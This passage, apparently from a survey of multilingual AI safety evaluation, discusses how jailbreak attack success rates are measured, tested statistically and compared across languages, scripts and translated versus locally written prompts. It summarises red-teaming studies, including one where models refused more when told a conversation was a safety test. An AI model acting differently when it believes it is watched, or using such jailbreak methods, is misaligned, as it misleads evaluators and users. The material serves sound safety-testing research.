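where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. When $a$ is small, many prompts have a chance near zero and the rate climbs slowly. Using 100 tries per request, their method predicted the rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. Putting each request's observed success rate into the averaging formula gave an error of 12 points, partly because that approach treats a request that failed 100 times as one that can never succeed. A multilingual tester could fit a curve for each language and see whether the curves cross.

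Published figures often make even this basic check impossible. According to VentureBeat, a technology news site, Anthropic reported prompt-injection results for Claude Opus 4.8 at several numbers of attempts, OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 on a different kind of test, and Google published none for Gemini 3. The number of attempts can greatly change the result. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes a rate for GPT 5.6 Sol of 3.1% with one attempt and 20.0% with fifteen. The rate for Claude Opus 5 is 2.0% with fifteen attempts, so comparing it with the one-attempt figure for GPT 5.6 Sol would make the two models look much closer than they are at equal attempts.

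### Sampling error and paired tests

Two rates can estimate exactly the right quantities and still differ by chance. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the data reasonably well. For an observed rate $\hat{p}$ from $n$ independent prompts, the Wilson interval is

$$\frac{\hat{p}+\dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

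with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. Ten successes in 100 prompts give an interval from about 5.5% to 17.4%, so a second language with a measured rate of 15% might not be any worse.

Detecting a difference between low attack success rates takes far more prompts than detecting one between high rates. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a test needs about 4,670 prompts for each of two models to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. AdvBench, the prompt set used for the best-known GPT-4 result, has 520.

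The effective number is often smaller still, because many prompts are near-copies of each other. For groups of $m$ similar prompts whose outcomes have a within-group correlation of $\rho$, the usual correction divides the number of prompts by $1+(m-1)\rho$. With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. Several replies to one prompt are correlated in the same way, so ten replies to each of 100 prompts carry less information than one reply to each of 1,000 independent prompts.

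Translated prompts create another kind of dependence. A request that succeeds in English is more likely than average to succeed in Kiswahili, because the model handles that request badly. Testers should therefore compare the two versions of each request with a paired test such as McNemar's, which uses only the requests whose outcomes differ between the languages and tests whether more of them succeed in one language than in the other. Suppose 100 requests produce 10 successes in English and 20 in Kiswahili, as follows.

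| | Success in Kiswahili | Failure in Kiswahili |
|---|---|---|
| Success in English | 8 | 2 |
| Failure in English | 12 | 78 |

Fourteen requests changed outcome, 12 in one direction and 2 in the other. If language made no difference, each would be as likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With $b$ and $c$ for the two counts, the exact two-sided p-value, which is the probability of a split at least this uneven by chance, is

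$$2\sum_{i=0}^{\min(b,c)}\binom{b+c}{i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c} \approx 0.013.$$

Fisher's exact test, which treats the two sets of prompts as unrelated, gives a p-value of about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. But pairing doesn't always strengthen the evidence. If the 10 English successes and the 20 Kiswahili ones had all been on different requests, McNemar's test would have given 0.10. The rates would be 10% and 20% in either case, so readers can't run the right test unless testers publish the outcome for each request.

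### Dozens of languages

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm one time in 20 when there is no real difference. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) notes that 60 such tests produce about three false alarms on average. A study that compares 60 languages with English would therefore flag about three of them on average, even if the system were equally safe in all 61.

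Picking out the worst language causes a similar problem even without a formal test. If 40 languages all have a true rate of 10% and are tested with 100 prompts per language, the highest measured rate will typically be about 17% and the lowest about 4%. A paper could easily report this as a fourfold gap. Testing the apparent worst language again with new prompts would usually expose the mistake.

Statistical corrections reduce false alarms but miss some real gaps. Holm's method multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) translated either the opening instruction or the harmful content of 190 harmful requests into Spanish or Chinese and left the rest in English. For Spanish, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 5 percentage points more often when the instruction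 was the translated part. The outcomes split 12 to 2, as in the invented example above, so the p-value was again 0.013. Holm's correction for six tests raised it to 0.065, above the usual 0.05 threshold. With Mistral Small 4, the Spanish difference was 13.7 points, on a split of 28 to 2, and it remained significant after correction for twelve tests.

For a first screening of many languages, testers can use the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged languages. Holm's method limits the chance of even one false alarm. Testers can also run fewer tests by choosing the important comparisons before they see the data, as Zhou and colleagues did for their first two models.

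### What a low rate can establish

Kaur objects to the conclusion that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. For example, if a model gives no harmful replies to 520 independent prompts, the 95% upper limit on its harm rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. The chance of seeing no failures in all 520 would be only 0.5% if the true rate were 1%, and 59% if it were 0.1%.

| True harm rate | Prompts needed to keep the chance of a clean result below 5% |
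|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A few hundred good prompts per language can rule out common failures. Ruling out rare ones would take tens of thousands per language, which is unrealistic for languages where native speakers must write or check each prompt.

Kaur also calculates how much a result should change someone's mind. If the question is whether the true rate is 1% or 0.5%, finding no harmful replies to 520 prompts shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. Even one harmful reply favours the lower rate, since a rate of 1% would produce about five. If the question is whether the rate is 0.1% or 0.05%, finding no harmful replies shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of only 1.3, and finding one shifts them towards the higher rate by about 1.5.

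A high success rate does not by itself make an attack a good test. If an attack campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, its failure against a new model multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. If the campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models but also 85% of safe ones, its failure multiplies those odds by only 1.5. Kaur therefore wants testers to run each procedure on a model known to have the harmful ability.

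Testing the same prompts on a model with no safety training is especially important outside English. If garbled Guarani prompts produce few harmful replies even from that model, a low attack success rate in Guarani is very weak evidence that safeguards work. The model used for this check would have to be competent in Guarani, and such a model may be hard to find.

The upper limit also applies only to requests like the ones tested. Kaur compared two English benchmarks with 9,089 messages that people had sent to chatbots, and found that the benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to each other as to the messages. Most of those messages came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks may still resemble real attacks. But a tester making a claim about Bengali users needs evidence about what those users send.

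### Comparisons within one study

These objections don't rule out a controlled comparison. Many of the differences that spoil comparisons between papers disappear when one team sends matched prompts to one system, with the same settings and number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest fixing the comparison with GCG this way, by giving GCG 392 tries as well.

Differences within a study can also be steadier than the rates. In a pilot experiment by Zhou and colleagues, replacing one judge with another raised the overall share of unsafe replies from 6.4% to 17.4%, but the difference between matched versions of the prompts only moved from 11.5 to 9.9 percentage points. This is good evidence for the value of matched designs, though it covers only two high-resource languages. A judge that errs equally often in both languages will usually shrink a gap without reversing it. But a judge that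 errs more in Telugu than in English can create a gap where none exists, and a matched design won't reveal the problem.

Some multilingual studies check for this. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) had native speakers label 100 replies in each language. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) tested AI agents in multi-turn conversations in seven languages. It had people check a sample of the judges' decisions in all seven and gave a 95% interval for each language relative to English. It found that attacks in other languages were not consistently more successful than attacks in English. This is compatible with the GPT-4 results in Zulu and Scots Gaelic, which came from single requests to a chatbot, but a difference between languages in one setting may not appear in another.

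A small change in test conditions can remove a gap between languages. Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, tested four open models in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada. They put a note before each prompt, in the same language, saying that the conversation was a safety test. The note raised refusals of harmful requests by 10.6 percentage points in English and by an average of 14.4 in the Indian languages. Without it, the models refused less often in the Indian languages than in English, and with it the rates were level. Both comparisons were well controlled, but whether a tester found a language gap would depend on which one they ran. The version without the note is probably closer to what users experience.

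Equal rates can also come from different failures. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found that the most successful version of an attack misses prompts that other versions get through. Likewise, a test in one language may miss requests that succeed in another. In the invented Kiswahili example, 22 of the 100 requests succeed in at least one language, more than in either alone, and a developer who fixed only the 20 Kiswahili failures would leave two English ones in place.

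Checks like these need records of every attempt, and Chouldechova and colleagues found that reanalysing published data was usually impossible without them. Developers' own documents report even less. In the nine that Kaur reviewed, only one result included both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials.

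## The case against relying on translated English prompts

Most multilingual tests start with an English prompt list because good ones already exist and a translation service can turn one into Hausa in minutes. Better translators can fix bad wording, but only someone who knows northern Nigeria can add a local fraud that the English writers had never heard of.

### Ways to build the prompts

Machine translation is the cheapest way to produce multilingual test prompts. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, put 100 English prompts into five languages, sent them to a small open model and had another model judge the replies. The run took about two hours on a laptop. Researchers who use machine translation usually check a sample of the output. For *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), a human annotator proofread 100 randomly chosen Google translations and agreed with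 about 97% of them.

A common automatic check is back-translation, in which a machine translates the prompt back into English and the tester compares the result with the original. This catches lost meaning but favours literal wording, because a stiff, word-for-word translation may come back intact while a natural idiom may come back looking wrong. Language models can also check the translation directly. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), two models checked whether each translated request kept its action, target and constraints, and passed between 86.5% and 100% of them. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) cautions that such screening is quality control and does not verify that the two versions mean the same. Automatic checks are also hardest to trust in the smallest languages.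 Igala, spoken in Nigeria, appears in no major multilingual language-technology benchmark, according to *LSR* (2026), so there is little evidence of how well automatic tools handle it.

Having native speakers check the translations costs more, since each language needs at least one bilingual person willing to read harmful material. Some teams have them correct every prompt, while others have them check only a sample. In *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), for example, software scored every translated prompt and native speakers rated 50 per language.

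Transcreation changes the content of a prompt as well as its language. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-step procedure for adapting American prompts for South Korea. A native Korean speaker marks the US-specific references, translates the prompt, replaces those references with comparable Korean ones, and translates the result back into English to confirm that the intent is unchanged. Where the original attack hid its text, for example by reversing it, the translator decoded the text first and then hid it again. Lee and colleagues barred these contributors from using AI tools to write prompts.

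Prompts that people write in the target language from the start are the most expensive. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a test of guard models in ten African languages, began with queries from 155 African specialists in various fields.

In *LinguaSafe*, Ning, Gu and colleagues (2025) combined several of these methods to produce 45,000 entries in 12 languages. Native speakers helped them gather text from forums and social media, and two guard models picked out the harmful items. However, a guard model that doesn't detect a Serbian slur will leave it out of the test. They also adapted English datasets in three automated stages. A machine translated each entry, a language model listed the errors and scored whether the text still worked as a safety test, and a model rewrote the entries that scored too low. Human annotators then reviewed the results.

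In samples of the adapted entries, plain machine translation produced errors in 71% of the Bengali entries and 36% of the Malay ones. The full process cut these rates to 12% and 3%. Not every error changes the meaning of a request, but the Bengali rate suggests that skipping the review is risky. The need for review also limits coverage. Ning and colleagues stopped at 12 languages partly because they lacked people to check more.

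The instructions for *LinguaSafe* allowed reviewers to make an entry more harmful than the English original but never less, so a Bengali prompt may be harsher than its source. The paper's "vulnerability score" combines errors in recognising harmful text with unsafe replies, so it isn't an attack success rate. GPT-4o scored 15.6 in English, 16.2 in Czech and 30.5 in Hungarian, where lower is safer. Ning and colleagues break these scores down by language and type of harm, but not by whether a prompt was native or adapted. The Hungarian score could therefore reflect weaker safeguards in Hungarian or harsher test material.

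Crowdsourcing brings in many more authors. *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark* describes a contest that the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, ran with Zindi, a data-science platform. The 320 participants submitted more than 42,000 attacks. The organisers removed malformed entries and near-duplicates, had several language models score each remaining attack on a 20-point scale that included cultural specificity, and kept only those that worked again under controlled settings. That left 4,216 tests, about a tenth of the submissions.

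Swahili makes up 33.4% of the tests and Akan 3.2%, or roughly 1,400 and 135 tests, so the benchmark can support much firmer conclusions in Swahili than in Akan. tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* reports that the organisers, who published the set on 29 July 2026, released no failure rates for any model. The share of attacks that survived can't be used as a failure rate, because the organisers removed duplicates as well as failed attacks. Every test has already broken some model, so a high failure rate for that model would be unsurprising and would be weak evidence of how often an ordinary Hausa request gets a harmful answer.

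### Harms that translation leaves out

*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses *jeonse* fraud as an example of a harm that nobody would find by translating generic English prompts. Under *jeonse*, many South Korean tenants give their landlord a large deposit, which swindlers try to steal. A model might refuse every translated request about credit-card fraud and still help someone steal a tenant's *jeonse* deposit.

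Gaikwad makes the argument more general. A benchmark fixes a list of harms in advance, and a human or automated attacker working from that list can search it thoroughly without noticing what is missing. Gaikwad compares this with bank security around 1990, when cryptographers concentrated on the mathematics of cash machines while almost all fraud came from faulty installation and human procedure. Gaikwad also cites pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen. Manufacturers calibrated them mostly on light-skinned people, and a study later found that they missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white ones. More tests on light-skinned patients would not have revealed the problem.

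The argument is strong where a harm depends on local law, institutions or slang, but weaker for a request about making explosives, since the chemistry is the same in Seoul and Chicago. It also leaves open whether including the missing harms would raise or lower the attack success rate. A model might never have learned to refuse questions about *jeonse* fraud, or it might refuse them as it would questions about any other fraud.

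### Success rates with local prompts

Choi and colleagues' test covers ten countries, with one language for each. It has five broad categories of harm, each with five subtypes that are the same everywhere and five that are specific to the country. A language model with web search proposed the local subtypes, and other models drafted requests. Two native speakers per country then reviewed 200 requests and kept 150. All 20 annotators had lived in their country for at least 15 years.

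An attacker model then disguised each request in three ways. Choi and colleagues kept a disguise only after it succeeded against one of three other models, which gave 450 attacks per country. The table shows how often the attacks worked on some of the ten leading models they tested.

| Attack success rate (%) | United States | Germany | Japan | South Korea | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 40.4 | 36.2 | 58.0 | 45.3 | 63.8 |
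| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.4 | 43.3 | 38.9 | 61.8 | 78.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 9.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.1 | 37.8 | 21.1 | 38.9 | 26.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.0 | 94.7 | 92.9 | 97.8 | 68.7 |
| Mean of all ten models | 34.5 | 43.9 | 47.9 | 52.8 | 57.0 |

Among the ten countries, the American prompts had the lowest average attack success rate, though not for every model. The differences could come from the language, the harms specific to each country or the strength of the attacks the search happened to find there. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of language and country because they used one language per country. They propose comparing countries that share a language, such as Spain, Mexico and Argentina.

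In their closest test of local harms, the average success rate was 45.3% for country-specific subtypes and 44.2% for shared ones. The small difference probably understates the effect of local content, because the shared prompts also named local banks, apps and laws. But it gives little support to the idea that models are especially vulnerable to harms unique to one country.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. They used Google Translate to translate the English prompt set Do-Not-Answer into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and had native speakers correct the translations. The same speakers then rewrote each prompt to sound like something a person in their community would say, without changing the harmful intent. The resulting dataset, LoDNA, has a literal and a localized version of each request.

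They tested small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and looked mainly at the models' internal activations. Let $r_{\text{en}}$ be the difference between the average activations for harmful and for safe prompts in English, and $r_{\ell}$ the same difference in another language. The share of the English signal that survives is

$$100 \times \frac{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\ell}}{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{en}}}.$$

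A value of 100 would mean that a harmful Hausa prompt moves the activations as far in the English "harmful" direction as a harmful English prompt does. At the layer they examined most closely, nearly every combination of model and language was below 10, and several were negative. The exception was Swahili in a Llama model, at 27.3 for literal prompts and 27.7 for localized ones. Twi in a Qwen model was at 8.6 for literal prompts and 6.6 for localized ones. These results are less encouraging than those of Aziz and colleagues, who found a usable signal of harm in most languages, but the two teams used different prompts and measured different things.

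Oppong and colleagues considered automated judges too unreliable in these languages to report an attack success rate. Instead, they calculated how likely each model was to start a standard refusal, for example with the Swahili word for "sorry". The average was 1.05% for literal prompts and 1.15% for localized ones. Localization could hardly have lowered a figure already near zero, so the result doesn't rule out an effect in models that refuse more often. The measure also misses refusals in unusual words or in the wrong language, and native speakers saw a lot of repetition and garbled text in the replies. For models this weak in Twi or Amharic, the lack of any working safeguard seems to matter more than rewriting the prompts.

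*How I Aligned Your Model* compares prompts in twelve languages and suggests that an average can hide what local prompts contribute. The researchers filled the same request templates with either generic or locally authentic details, and in a third version also let a model rephrase the request around the local detail. All three versions had attack success rates within three percentage points of each other, but the generic and local prompts often succeeded on different requests. Their Jaccard index, the number of requests that succeeded in both versions divided by the number that succeeded in at least one, was 0.45 for one model and 0.40 for the other. If both versions had equally many successes, each would have failed on about four in ten of the requests that succeeded in the other.

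That is a good reason for a developer who wants to find and fix failures to use both kinds of prompt. However, some of the disagreement could be chance. Two batches of generic prompts with different wording would also break a model on somewhat different requests, so culture accounts only for the disagreement beyond that.

### Separating language from setting

*ROK-FORTRESS*, from the data company Scale AI and South Korea's AI Safety Institute, is the only one of these tests that varies the language and the country separately. It has 1,235 adversarial tasks about weapons, political violence, crime and leaks of sensitive information. For 565 tasks the setting doesn't matter, so they exist only in English and Korean. The other 670 have four versions. A question about Groom Lake, an American military test site, would become:

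| | American setting | Korean setting |
|---|---|---|
| English | Groom Lake, in English | Anheung test site, in English |
| Korean | Groom Lake, in Korean | Anheung test site, in Korean |

Only the language changes down each column and only the setting changes across each row, so a test that compared just the top left and bottom right cells would mix the effects of language and setting.

Each task also has up to seven yes-or-no questions about harmful content in the reply. Three language models vote on each answer, and the answers carry weights from 1 to 3 according to severity. With $y_i = 1$ when the majority finds harmful item $i$, and $w_i$ for its weight, the score of a reply is

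$$100 \times \frac{\sum_i w_i y_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

or zero if the model refused. This measures how much harmful detail a reply gives, whereas an attack success rate counts replies.

Lee and colleagues found that switching from English to Korean lowered the harm score by about 10 points on average across 14 models, and switching from an American to a Korean setting lowered it by about 4. They had expected the Korean versions to get past safeguards more easily. In English, all 14 models scored lower with Korean places and institutions than with American ones. For two Korean models, K-EXAONE and Kanana 2, the effect of language was about 7 points smaller in a Korean setting than in an American one, so a tester who had only translated the American prompts would have overestimated the effect of language in a Korean setting.

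Korean looks safer partly because the models were more cautious in it. They also refused harmless requests more often in Korean, in some cases about twice as often. But when Lee and colleagues excluded refusals, 12 of the 14 models still gave less harmful content in Korean.

The origin of the attacks seems to explain much of the rest. Red-teamers had refined the English prompts over many rounds against American models, and the disguises they developed can become less effective in translation. To test this, Lee and colleagues removed the disguises and sent short, plain requests. The models complied only 9.6% of the time on average, and the overall difference between the languages almost disappeared, but this overall figure combined two opposite results. Five closed models from American companies complied less often in Korean than in English, by 4.5 percentage points on average. Five open models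 complied more often in Korean, by 6.0 points, as earlier studies of translated plain requests would predict.

This may also explain why *XL-SafetyBench* found South Korea riskier than the United States. Choi and colleagues searched for working attacks separately in each language, so the Korean attacks were tuned in Korean. The harms and models differ too, so this is only a plausible explanation. If it is right, translated English jailbreaks will make systems look safer outside English than they are, because the attacks lose some of their strength in translation.

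Other Korean studies have found higher success rates with culturally adapted prompts. Lee and colleagues mention CAGE, which compared adapted prompts with direct translations, and KSAFE-MM, which added images. Both covered a broader range of harms and used new or machine-written material, while *ROK-FORTRESS* swaps names and institutions but keeps the intent of each prompt the same. Data from one pair of countries isn't enough to tell which result is typical.

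### What matched translations can show

Suppose 300 prompts written by Hausa speakers succeed 20% of the time and 300 written by English speakers succeed 10% of the time. The system may be weaker in Hausa, or the Hausa speakers may have been more inventive, chosen milder requests that models rarely refuse, or written more bluntly. Collecting more prompts in the same way would not show which explanation is right, because no Hausa prompt has an English counterpart.

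Matched translations remove most of the differences between prompts that could explain a gap in attack success rate between languages. If a model refuses a request in English and answers the same request in Hausa, the request itself can't be the reason. The tester can also use a paired statistical test, which compares the results for each prompt and its translation. Translated prompts are therefore the better tool for testing whether refusal training carries over from English, provided that the translations are sound and the requests make sense where each language is spoken.

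Translated English prompts poorly estimate the risks Hausa speakers face. A better estimate requires prompts about the scams, medicines and politics where they live, in the words they would use. *TukaBench* (2026), a jailbreak benchmark for African languages, includes culturally grounded prompts and sends each one both plainly and in disguise. An attack success rate from prompts like these describes the risk more accurately, but it can't be subtracted from an English rate to measure a language gap.

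A team with 300 prompts written by Hausa speakers can also translate them into English and test both versions. If a prompt about a local fraud succeeds in both languages, the model probably doesn't recognise the fraud, and more training in Hausa alone may not help. If it succeeds only in Hausa, the language is more likely the cause. This costs little more than the usual translation from English, and it tests for harms that English prompt writers didn't choose.

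### Whether poor translation hides weaknesses

Marx and Dunaiski (2026) conclude in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* that translation quality is the critical factor in whether a jailbreak works in these languages. Their main evidence is that the share of harmful conversations rose from 59.8% with automatic translation to 75.8% with human red-teamers.

Marx and Dunaiski started from 537 conversations in which people had jailbroken a model in English over several turns. They used Google to translate these into Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu and then back into English. They compared each back-translation with the original on three standard similarity measures, and kept only conversations that scored more than one standard deviation above the average for their language on all three. Only 55 passed. In the automatic test, a program sent these prompts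 one after another to seven models, regardless of how the models replied.

In the human test, native speakers corrected the opening prompt and then continued the conversation for up to ten messages. They could adapt to each reply, and they decided when the model had produced something harmful. The human test therefore added a live attacker and a different judge as well as better wording. It also covered only three models and left out Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most resistant model in the automatic test.

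| Harmful conversations (%) | Automatic | Human | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7 | 88.1 | +15.3 |
| Afrikaans | 69.4 | 89.4 | +20.0 |
| Kiswahili | 62.3 | 63.3 | +1.0 |
| isiZulu | 49.1 | 61.7 | +12.7 |
| isiXhosa | 45.7 | 58.0 | +12.3 |

The English row is the most useful because English needed no translation, yet its attack success rate was still 15.3 points higher in the human test than in the automatic one. The average rise for the four African languages was 11.5 points. If the English rise came from using a live attacker, a different judge and fewer models, only Afrikaans has a further rise, of about 5 points, that translation could explain. The pooled figures of 59.8% for the automatic test and 75.8% for the human test also exaggerate the change. The automatic figure is the unweighted average of the five languages, but the unweighted average for the human test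 is 72.1%, so the 75.8% must give some languages more weight than others.

The Kiswahili result depends on one translator. In isiZulu, which had three, individual testers' success rates ranged from 29% to 79%, so a single person's result is weak evidence about the language.

Marx and Dunaiski have some better evidence for their conclusion. In the automatic test, isiXhosa and isiZulu prompts produced more irrelevant and nonsensical replies than prompts in the other languages, as we would expect if they had lost their meaning in translation. Marx and Dunaiski also report correlations of about 0.9 between translation scores and attack success. But the languages that Google translates worst are probably also the ones the models understand worst, and four translated languages are too few to separate the effects of poor translation from those of poor understanding.

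They also tested 47 single requests from MultiJail, and only DeepSeek's model had an attack success rate above 10% in any language. They infer that safeguards have improved, because an older ChatGPT model had a rate of 83.49% in Kiswahili. That older figure can't be for plain requests, for which Deng and colleagues reported 7.94% in the same language, so the rates have hardly changed when the same kind of request is compared.

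Gaikwad's laptop experiment supports the opposite view, that translation errors don't explain the language gap. It tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on requests from HarmBench, a public English set. Gaikwad dropped the 25 copyright prompts because a model that can't write fluent Yoruba can't reproduce Yoruba song lyrics, even if it doesn't refuse. On the remaining 75 prompts, the judge rated none of the English replies unsafe, compared with 35 of the 375 replies (9.3%) in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog.

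To check the translations, Gaikwad had a second translator produce its own versions and kept only the prompts for which the two versions were reasonably similar, measured by shared sequences of characters. No language's attack success rate changed by more than 2.4 percentage points. The original rates ranged from 6.7% in Tagalog to 10.7% in Swahili and Bengali, so even a drop of that size would have left every language above 4%, compared with zero in English.

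Gaikwad's significance test treats the 375 replies as independent, although they come from the same 75 requests in five languages. A paired test for each language avoids this problem. All the changed outcomes go in the same direction, with eight each in Swahili and Bengali (exact p ≈ 0.008), seven each in Hindi and Yoruba (p ≈ 0.016), and five in Tagalog (p ≈ 0.06). After Holm's correction for five tests, the p-values for every language except Tagalog remain below 0.05. The gap is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

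The result could still be partly a measurement error. Two translation systems can make the same mistake, and the required level of agreement was low. No native speaker read the prompts or the replies, and the judge was a guard model with only 1 billion parameters. Seven unsafe labels, none confirmed by a Yoruba speaker, are weak evidence about Yoruba.

The cleanest comparison is still the one in MultiJail, which changed only the wording of the prompts. Replacing human translations with Google's raised ChatGPT's average unsafe rate by only about one percentage point. Together with Gaikwad's check, this suggests that translation quality has a small effect on the average for short, plain requests in languages that Google handles tolerably. Translation can go wrong in more places in a long conversation or an elaborate disguise, and nobody has yet run an equally clean test on those. Such a test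 would need to send machine-translated and corrected versions of the same fixed messages to the same models and score the responses with the same judge.

Translation errors can make a few prompts badly misleading even when their average effect is small. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) reports that translation quality was only weakly related to the safety gap, but that poor translations were unusually common among the prompts with the most extreme gaps. A team that can have native speakers read only some of its prompts should include those extreme cases along with a random sample.

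## The same request in different scripts and in mixed languages

Google Translate writes Hindi in Devanagari, the standard Hindi script, so a test built with it sends every Hindi request in that script. Users often type Hindi in Latin letters instead. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) studied WhatsApp messages to a maternal health charity in India and found that 83% of the Hindi messages, 73% of the Telugu ones and about 39% of the Marathi ones were romanized. If a model refuses a request in Devanagari but answers it in Latin letters, a test that uses only Devanagari can't detect the failure.

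### Bytes, tokens and familiar spellings

"I am going to the market" can take at least four forms in Bangla, also called Bengali:

| Written form | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Bangla script | আমি বাজারে যাচ্ছি |
| Romanized | ami bajare jacchi |
| Code-mixed, two scripts | আমি market-এ যাচ্ছি |
| Code-mixed, Latin letters only | ami market-e jacchi |

The first two versions both have 17 characters, counting spaces and vowel signs. Computers usually store text as bytes, with one byte for a basic Latin letter and three for a Bangla character, so the romanized version takes 17 bytes and the Bangla-script version 47. Many tokenizers start from bytes and merge the sequences that were common in the text used to build them. A tokenizer built mostly on English has few merges for Bangla, so it splits Bangla text into small pieces but probably keeps "market" whole. The model therefore receives a different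 token sequence for each of the four versions, though a Bangla speaker would understand them all.

The number of pieces depends heavily on the tokenizer. *Script Fragmentation and Format* (Bhowmik, Islam and colleagues, 2025) found that a Bangla word takes 7.9 tokens on average with Llama 3's tokenizer and 4.0 with one of Mistral's. Romanizing the text doesn't always reduce the number of tokens. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) compared about 10,000 strings per language in native script and in versions romanized by native speakers. A ratio below 1 means the romanized version needs fewer tokens.

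| Romanized tokens divided by native-script tokens | Hindi | Bangla | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o | 1.08 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Sarvam-30B, an Indian model | 1.23 | 1.37 | 1.12 |

Token counts seem to explain only a small part of how well models handle a script. Bhowmik and colleagues found a weak correlation (r = −0.23) between token counts and test scores. If long token sequences did cause safety failures, romanizing a request would tend to make a model with GPT-4's tokenizer safer and one with Sarvam's less safe.

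Familiar spelling may matter more than token count. In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Patil and colleagues (2026) asked models whether two names, such as a birth name and a pseudonym, belonged to the same person. With questions in Marathi, Qwen2.5-7B recognised 35.1% of matching pairs in Latin letters and 8.5% in Devanagari. Automatic romanization shortened the names from an average of 16.5 tokens to between 8 and 10 but didn't reliably improve accuracy, while conventional Latin spellings restored it. The automatic spellings matched the conventional ones for fewer than 5% of names, so safety tests that romanize their prompts by machine may also use spellings that are unfamiliar to the model.

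Filters also depend on the written forms in their training data. In *BanglaShield*, Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether safety judgments hold when Bangla is written in a different form. They trained versions of a small classifier on one form at a time and measured macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that reflects both missed cases and false alarms. The version trained on Bangla script scored 87.2 on Bangla script and 39.4 on romanized text, while the one trained on romanized text scored 80.2 on romanized text and 44.7 on Bangla script. Training on all three forms in the study gave at least 84.4 on each. The drop between forms is large enough to matter, though the scores are probably higher than the classifier would get in real use, because more than four in five of the safe test prompts were customer complaints built from templates.

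### Pairing the written forms

To isolate the effect of script, a tester needs the same request, with the same label, in each script, because separate collections may differ in other ways. *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026), a study of hate speech detection in Urdu, found that models were more consistent on romanized Urdu than on Urdu in its usual script. But the romanized posts came from a different dataset and may simply have been easier to classify.

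Khullar and colleagues had GPT-4o translate 453 health questions into both native script and romanized text. Five models sorted them by urgency, and their scores averaged 5.4 points lower on the romanized versions. The researchers also had GPT-4o convert real romanized messages back into native script. GPT-4o's score on those messages rose from 75.9 to 80.1, slightly above the 78.5 it got on messages that users had written in native script. The result is good evidence that the spelling, and not just what people chose to ask, caused the errors, although the study tested how well models sort health questions, not whether they refuse harmful ones.

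*BanglaShield* applies the paired design to safety. Kabir and colleagues collected 10,245 Bangla prompts from six sources and labelled them safe, offensive, harmful or severe. A translation model romanized each prompt, and a separate procedure replaced about 40% of the words with English, Hindi or Urdu ones. The test set has 2,049 prompts in all three forms, 1,351 of them unsafe. Six language models and three guard models classified the prompts, and the language models then replied to the unsafe ones.

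In the table, "missed" is the share of unsafe prompts that a system labelled safe. "Helped" is the share of harmful and severe requests that a model complied with. It is the closest figure to an attack success rate.

| (%) | Missed: Bangla script | Missed: code-mixed | Missed: romanized | Helped: Bangla script | Helped: code-mixed | Helped: romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 51.8 | 55.5 | 61.2 | 44.2 | 47.5 | 53.0 |
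| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 54.4 | 24.3 | 23.3 | 29.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.2 | 46.8 | 60.7 | 37.3 | 37.2 | 41.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 47.4 | 47.3 | 49.1 | 37.2 | 41.1 | 40.5 |
| TigerLLM, built for Bangla | 47.6 | 49.6 | 67.4 | 39.8 | 35.4 | 21.9 |
| Command A+ | 49.2 | 57.9 | 87.8 | 32.0 | 34.9 | 17.8 |
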